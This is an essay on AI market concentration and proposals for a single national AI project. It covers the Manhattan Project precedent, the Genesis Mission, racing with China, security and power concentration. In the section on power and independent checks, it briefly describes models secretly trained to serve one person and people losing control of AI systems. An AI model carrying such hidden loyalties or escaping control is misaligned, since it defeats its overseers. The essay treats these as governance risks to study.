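Refocusing cannot explain the concentration in chipmaking, because TSMC and ASML held their positions before any AI developer declared a code red. It also did not drive out the challengers. Amazon concentrated on one model and within a year had a much stronger one than before. Microsoft refocused to depend less on OpenAI. Both decisions reduced variety inside the company but kept a supplier in the market, or perhaps added one. More suppliers should mean lower prices, though in the race models of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues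 they can also make the race more dangerous.

Amazon could attempt this only because it is so large. It forecasts $220 billion of capital spending for 2026 and trained Ergo on its own cloud. A start-up following the same plan would have to rent the chips, possibly from Amazon. This supports the view that access to compute determines who can enter.

However, access to compute does not decide who leads. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and still fell behind in coding the next summer. Meta owned more than OpenAI rented and had weaker models. SpaceXAI owned huge data centres and earned more by renting all of one and part of another to a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The differences among companies that already have enough chips seem to come more from their choices about what to build, including whether to refocus,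 and from the experience of the people building it.

When companies refocus, the smaller markets they leave do become more concentrated. OpenAI closed its Sora video generator in 2026, and Amazon stopped developing Reel and Canvas a few months later, mostly for the same reason. Customers now have fewer video generators from large American developers to choose from, although Google and Chinese companies such as MiniMax still offer them.

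The same is partly true of researchers. Amazon hired the leaders of Adept and Covariant, Microsoft hired the leaders of Inflection and some of Ai2's, and Meta hired a founder of Thinking Machines. Each time, a smaller organisation lost people whom a very rich one wanted for its main project. Refocusing also pushed researchers out of large companies and into start-ups. Tworek left OpenAI to found a company, and Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals left Google to do the same. Whether those start-ups become serious competitors will depend heavily on whether they can rent enough chips.

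Anthropic shows how far a developer can get without owning data centres. According to Epoch AI, by May 2026 its sales were growing faster than those of any previous company of its size. But three of its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and SpaceX, also sell models that compete with Claude. They will probably keep renting to Anthropic as long as it pays more than their own models could earn from the same chips. If one of those models became good enough that its owner needed all its data centres to run it, Anthropic would have to find a new supplier while every other developer was also looking for capacity.

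## Proposals for a single national AI project

Governments could take control of AI development. Since 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress, a former OpenAI researcher and several others have proposed or predicted a national project to build AGI that would use much of the country's compute and talent. If it were the only AI project, the industry would score the maximum of 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. The project's managers could still divide its chips among many methods. Most of these proposals invoke the Manhattan Project, whose managers also spread their money across many methods.

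### How the Manhattan Project spent its money

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project during the Second World War to build an atomic bomb. According to *The Race for AI Supremacy Just Entered a New Phase* (Navellier, 2026), the project employed more than 130,000 people at its peak and cost tens of billions of today's dollars. Most of those people built and operated factories, and only a few thousand worked at the weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. AI development needs more money and far fewer people. The largest cloud companies are investing nearly $700 billion in 2026, at least seven times what the whole Manhattan Project cost, while Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September.

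In 1942 nobody knew which method would make enough material for a bomb. The government's scientific advisers recommended pursuing all five methods they had considered, which were three ways to separate the useful form of uranium and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, soon dropped one of the uranium methods. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one plant separated uranium with magnets and another forced uranium gas through porous barriers. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. Each of the two uranium plants cost about a quarter of the roughly $2 billion, in the dollars of the time, that the project had spent by the end of 1945. Hanford cost about a fifth and the Los Alamos laboratory about 4%.

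Neither uranium plant alone could have enriched enough uranium in time. In 1945 engineers ran a third plant, which used heat, and then the other two in sequence, so that each enriched the uranium further. The plutonium bomb depended even more on a second method. Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, but in 1944 tests showed that plutonium from large reactors would start to react too early and spoil the explosion. A small group had already been working on a design that used explosives to squeeze the plutonium. The laboratory moved much of its staff to that design, and the first test succeeded a year later.

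Los Alamos refocused quickly once it had the evidence because it had kept working on a cheap alternative. Nelson later recommended the same order of work. The Army also built full-size plants in parallel because it feared that Germany would finish first. Nelson thought this kind of hedge was too expensive for aircraft.

### Who could object

Groves told workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs, and most of Congress approved the money without knowing its purpose. Vice President Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

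Scientists who knew the project's purpose could object only through its own channels. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project, collected 70 signatures on a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb without first offering Japan detailed terms of surrender. The petition went through Groves's office and did not reach Truman before the bombs fell. Another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. Secrecy rules kept him from explaining his reasons in public.

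### Proposals since 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI developers and cloud companies to join it more or less voluntarily, in an arrangement like defence contracting. He thought start-ups could not protect superintelligence from foreign spies, and that a secure American lead would leave time to work on alignment.

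In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, listed in its *2024 Executive Summary*. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts the government's orders ahead of a supplier's other customers.

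The commission's plan called for government money and priority but did not require companies to merge. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would need "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. If several companies held such contracts and kept competing, government money would speed up the domestic race that a single project is supposed to end.

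Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which twelve European countries founded to share machines that none could easily afford alone. CERN publishes its results and does no military work. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested an AI equivalent in 2017, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made the comparison in 2025 when she announced plans for large AI data centres. Such a laboratory would add a developer to the market and leave the existing ones in place. It could also be the cautious public competitor that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think might slow a race. UChicago Harris (2026) reports that Switzerland is advancing a similar model.

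Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has compared several forms of international project. In a discussion of that work, its researcher Rose Hadshar considers projects led by the United Nations, one government, private companies and a coalition. One model is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members' votes depended on their investment, so the United States initially had a majority. A government that wants to stay in charge might accept those terms more readily than CERN's, which give each member state one vote.

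### What the Genesis Mission is

President Trump's November 2025 order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares its program to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, government scientific data and AI tools. Scientists would use it on at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The order does not merge AI developers, regulate them or make AGI a goal.

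A year later the Genesis Mission consisted of many small projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 in the first year. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised $2.5 billion, partly in compute and access to models. If all of that went to the 297 projects, each would get about $25 million on average. The combined commitments are less than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

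Congress has been reluctant to increase funding for the Genesis Mission. Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work at about $468 million. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that it was "limited by funding". He also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

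Trump has considered having the government take stakes in AI companies without merging them. Asked by TIME about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He cited Intel, where the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares and got no board seat. OpenAI had reportedly discussed a 5% stake. A government that owned shares in several rivals would gain little when one beat another, so it might prefer that they race less intensely, but stakes this small would give it little influence over them.

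In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argued for public ownership because he did not trust a few very rich men with such a dangerous technology. The R Street Institute argued against government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that calls for central control have accompanied every major technological revolution.

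The Manhattan Project is also a poor guide to how a government would start a national AI project. The historian Adam Tooze pointed out in a Financial Times column, which Al Bayan published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), that the state ran the wartime project, whereas businessmen lead today's AI race. The Army had no bomb companies to absorb in 1942, but an American AI project would have to buy, contract with or take over companies that already have shareholders and customers. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, similarly warned that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy.

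### Racing at home and with China

Hadshar and her colleague Tom Davidson compared one project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They concluded that the effect of centralising was very unclear, but their best guess was that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

The most obvious benefit of a single project is that it would have no domestic rival. In Gan's model, a lone developer moves about as slowly as three developers bound by a common rule. Davidson and Hadshar expect a smaller benefit in practice, because teams inside one project can still race each other and regulators could slow several companies without merging them. They add that companies may also compete on safety, for instance by publishing safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Anthropic and then OpenAI admitted outside evaluators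 in autumn 2026, a modest example of this kind of competition.

A merged American project would still be racing China. Supporters answer that pooling compute would lengthen the American lead, giving the project extra time it could spend on safety. This gain can be roughly estimated. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, a project with all five developers' compute would work about 1.9 times as fast as OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI alone would need 18 months to reach superintelligence, the leading Chinese developer would need 30, and compute keeps doubling every six months.

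| | American arrival | Chinese arrival | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country merges its developers | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| Only the United States merges them | 11.8 months | 30 months | 18.2 months |
| Both merge and gain the same speed | 11.8 months | 21.6 months | 9.8 months |

If the United States centralized its AI development and China did not, the American lead would grow by about six months. If China also centralized and sped up as much, the American lead would shrink, because the same speedup saves more time for the country that is further behind. China may have too few chips to gain as much, and Davidson and Hadshar give this as one reason their pessimism could be wrong.

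The table also leaves out the time a merger takes. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in April 2023 and needed more than two years to take the lead. Some readers of Forethought's analysis replied that a central project would be much slower than several companies, and that a lot would depend on how competently the government managed it. A bad merger could easily cancel out a six-month gain. A slower project would be safer if no foreign developer were close behind, but otherwise it would lose its lead.

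A government might not slow down even if it had a long lead. By the end of 1944 American intelligence officers had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued at full speed and tested its first weapon eight months later. A project created to beat China would face similar pressure, and Davidson and Hadshar think a pause at the crucial moment might become politically harder even with a bigger lead. The commission's description of its programme as "dedicated to racing" makes this plausible.

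It is also doubtful that China is in this race yet. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aimed to spread AI through the economy rather than build AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Outsiders can't be sure of a government's private aims, and these could change quickly. But if both assessments are right, an openly declared American project might prompt China to start racing.

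Rendall and colleagues list three dangers in such a race. The United States could lose it. The race could also cause a war, since each side would find the other's AI hard to measure and might fear that it would soon be at a decisive disadvantage. And people could lose control of the systems that both sides were hurrying to build. Davidson and Hadshar mention that a war might begin with China blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, to slow the American project.

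### Security

One project has fewer networks to defend than four companies do, and it would probably get the government's best protection. Suppose spies have a 10% chance each year of stealing a leading model from any one developer. If four developers each face that risk independently, the chance that at least one loses its model in a given year is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A single project with the same defences would face a 10% chance.

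The same defences might not be enough, though, because spies would try harder to steal from a project that held everything. In the example, a single project is safer only if the extra attacks do not push its risk above 34%. A successful thief would also get the whole country's best work. A very large project could be harder to secure because it had more staff and buildings. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect centralising to protect better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the means to steal the work and would have a stronger motive to do so. They also see no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

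The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for keeping a national AI project secure. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in August 1949. They did so despite secrecy so strict that most of Congress did not know about the project. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would be even easier to use than stolen bomb details, because the thief would need only chips to run them.

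### Power and independent checks

Davidson and Hadshar give three reasons why a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any company has now. It would have less need to sell its best models because no competitor would offer similar ones, so the public might get weaker or more expensive AI. And it would work more closely with the government, because a president can supervise one project far more closely than five.

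Some critics fear that, in the extreme case, a few people could use the project to seize permanent control of a country. Someone inside might secretly train the models to serve a particular person, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

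Lawmakers could limit the project by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, requiring its risk assessments to be published, and banning it from lobbying or investing in the media. Such limits last only as long as the government keeps them, whereas a company in a competitive market loses customers if it withholds its best products, whatever the law says. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that seemed strong enough to hold once the project became very powerful.

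A single project might need only one overseer, but it would leave fewer independent people able to judge its work. In 1945 most people who could judge the Manhattan Project worked for it, and the rest didn't know it existed. Much of the public evidence about AI developers' safety work comes from people who left, such as Jan Leike and Alex Turner, or from evaluators who can compare companies' terms. A researcher who left a single national project would find no other frontier employer in the country, and might break secrecy law by explaining why they left. Inspectors inside the project would need Congress or the courts to guarantee their independence in advance.

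A single national project can make the same mistake in all its work, and without competitors the mistake might go unnoticed. Anthropic, for example, exposed Google's neglect of coding. A central project can reduce this risk by funding several methods, as the Manhattan Project did. But managers under pressure to win might cut the alternatives, as managers at OpenAI and Microsoft did.

Some people who replied to Forethought argued the opposite, that every extra project adds another chance of disaster. If each project independently has a 5% chance of building a catastrophically unsafe AI, the chance that at least one of four does is about 18.5%. When a prototype aircraft failed, the Air Force lost only money, so only the best of several attempts mattered. But if a single unsafe AI could harm everyone, the worst attempt would matter at least as much.

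The calculation holds only if the projects' risks are independent and a single project would be as careful as each of the four. If all four developers use nearly the same methods, they may share the same flaw, and merging them removes little danger. If a project with no competitors to expose its errors carries a risk above 18.5%, the country would be safer with four. Nobody has good estimates of how much the four projects' risks overlap or how risky a single project would be. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, which partly explains why they give so much weight to the danger of concentrated power.

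### Whether one project is inevitable

Some people who dislike the idea of a single project still want to start designing one, because they expect it to happen anyway. Training costs might grow until only one developer can pay them. Davidson and Hadshar reply that two developers can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, since each could cover its costs with half the revenue. Recent figures are mixed. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was up to 2.8 times its R&D compute spending, while OpenAI in 2025 spent more on R&D than it took in.

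A single project could also emerge if AI became able to improve itself so fast that the leader pulled far ahead of all its competitors. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. OpenAI's computing power grows fourfold a year, and at that rate a tenfold gap is a lead of about 20 months, or less if training methods also improve. The sales would keep rivals from falling too far behind, but a thief could also catch up to that point by stealing the weights from the least careful rival.

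A government interested in AGI does not have to concentrate the work in one project. It can buy weapons from several contractors, and it already uses AI models from several companies.

### Several developers under shared rules

Governments could try to get the main safety benefit of a merger by binding every developer to the same rules. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that developers might need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. A regulator with that power could block the training of a dangerous model but would not own one, so a corrupt or captured regulator could do less damage than the head of a national project. Such a regulator could still favour some companies or approve whatever a president wanted.

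Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose a version that leaves companies more freedom. The government would define in advance how much AI research could be automated before the risks became severe. Developers that crossed that line would face incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. Fist and colleagues want any rules to avoid putting cautious developers at a disadvantage or concentrating power in a few companies, and they are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the downsides.

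In effect, the proposal would have every developer refocus on safety at the same time, much as Microsoft stopped all its Windows teams in 2002. It would work only if inspectors could see how companies use their chips. Verification is one of the proposal's seven areas of work, but the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 does not provide it.

Davidson and Hadshar also describe a mixed arrangement. A central project would do only safety tests and *pre-training*, the long stage before reinforcement learning. Private companies would then adapt the resulting models and compete to sell them. This would end the race to build the largest models without giving one organisation control over how people use them. The arrangement suits the industry less well in 2026 than in 2024, because developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning. Companies could keep racing at that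 stage unless the project or a regulator controlled it too.

Davidson and Hadshar think that the difference between a good and a bad version of either system matters more than the number of projects. They also warn that a government able to run a national project well could probably regulate several companies well too. When nobody knows how competent the government will be, shared rules have a practical advantage, because the government can still merge the developers if the rules fail. Splitting up a national project would be harder, since it would mean taking power from the people who had the most advanced AI.
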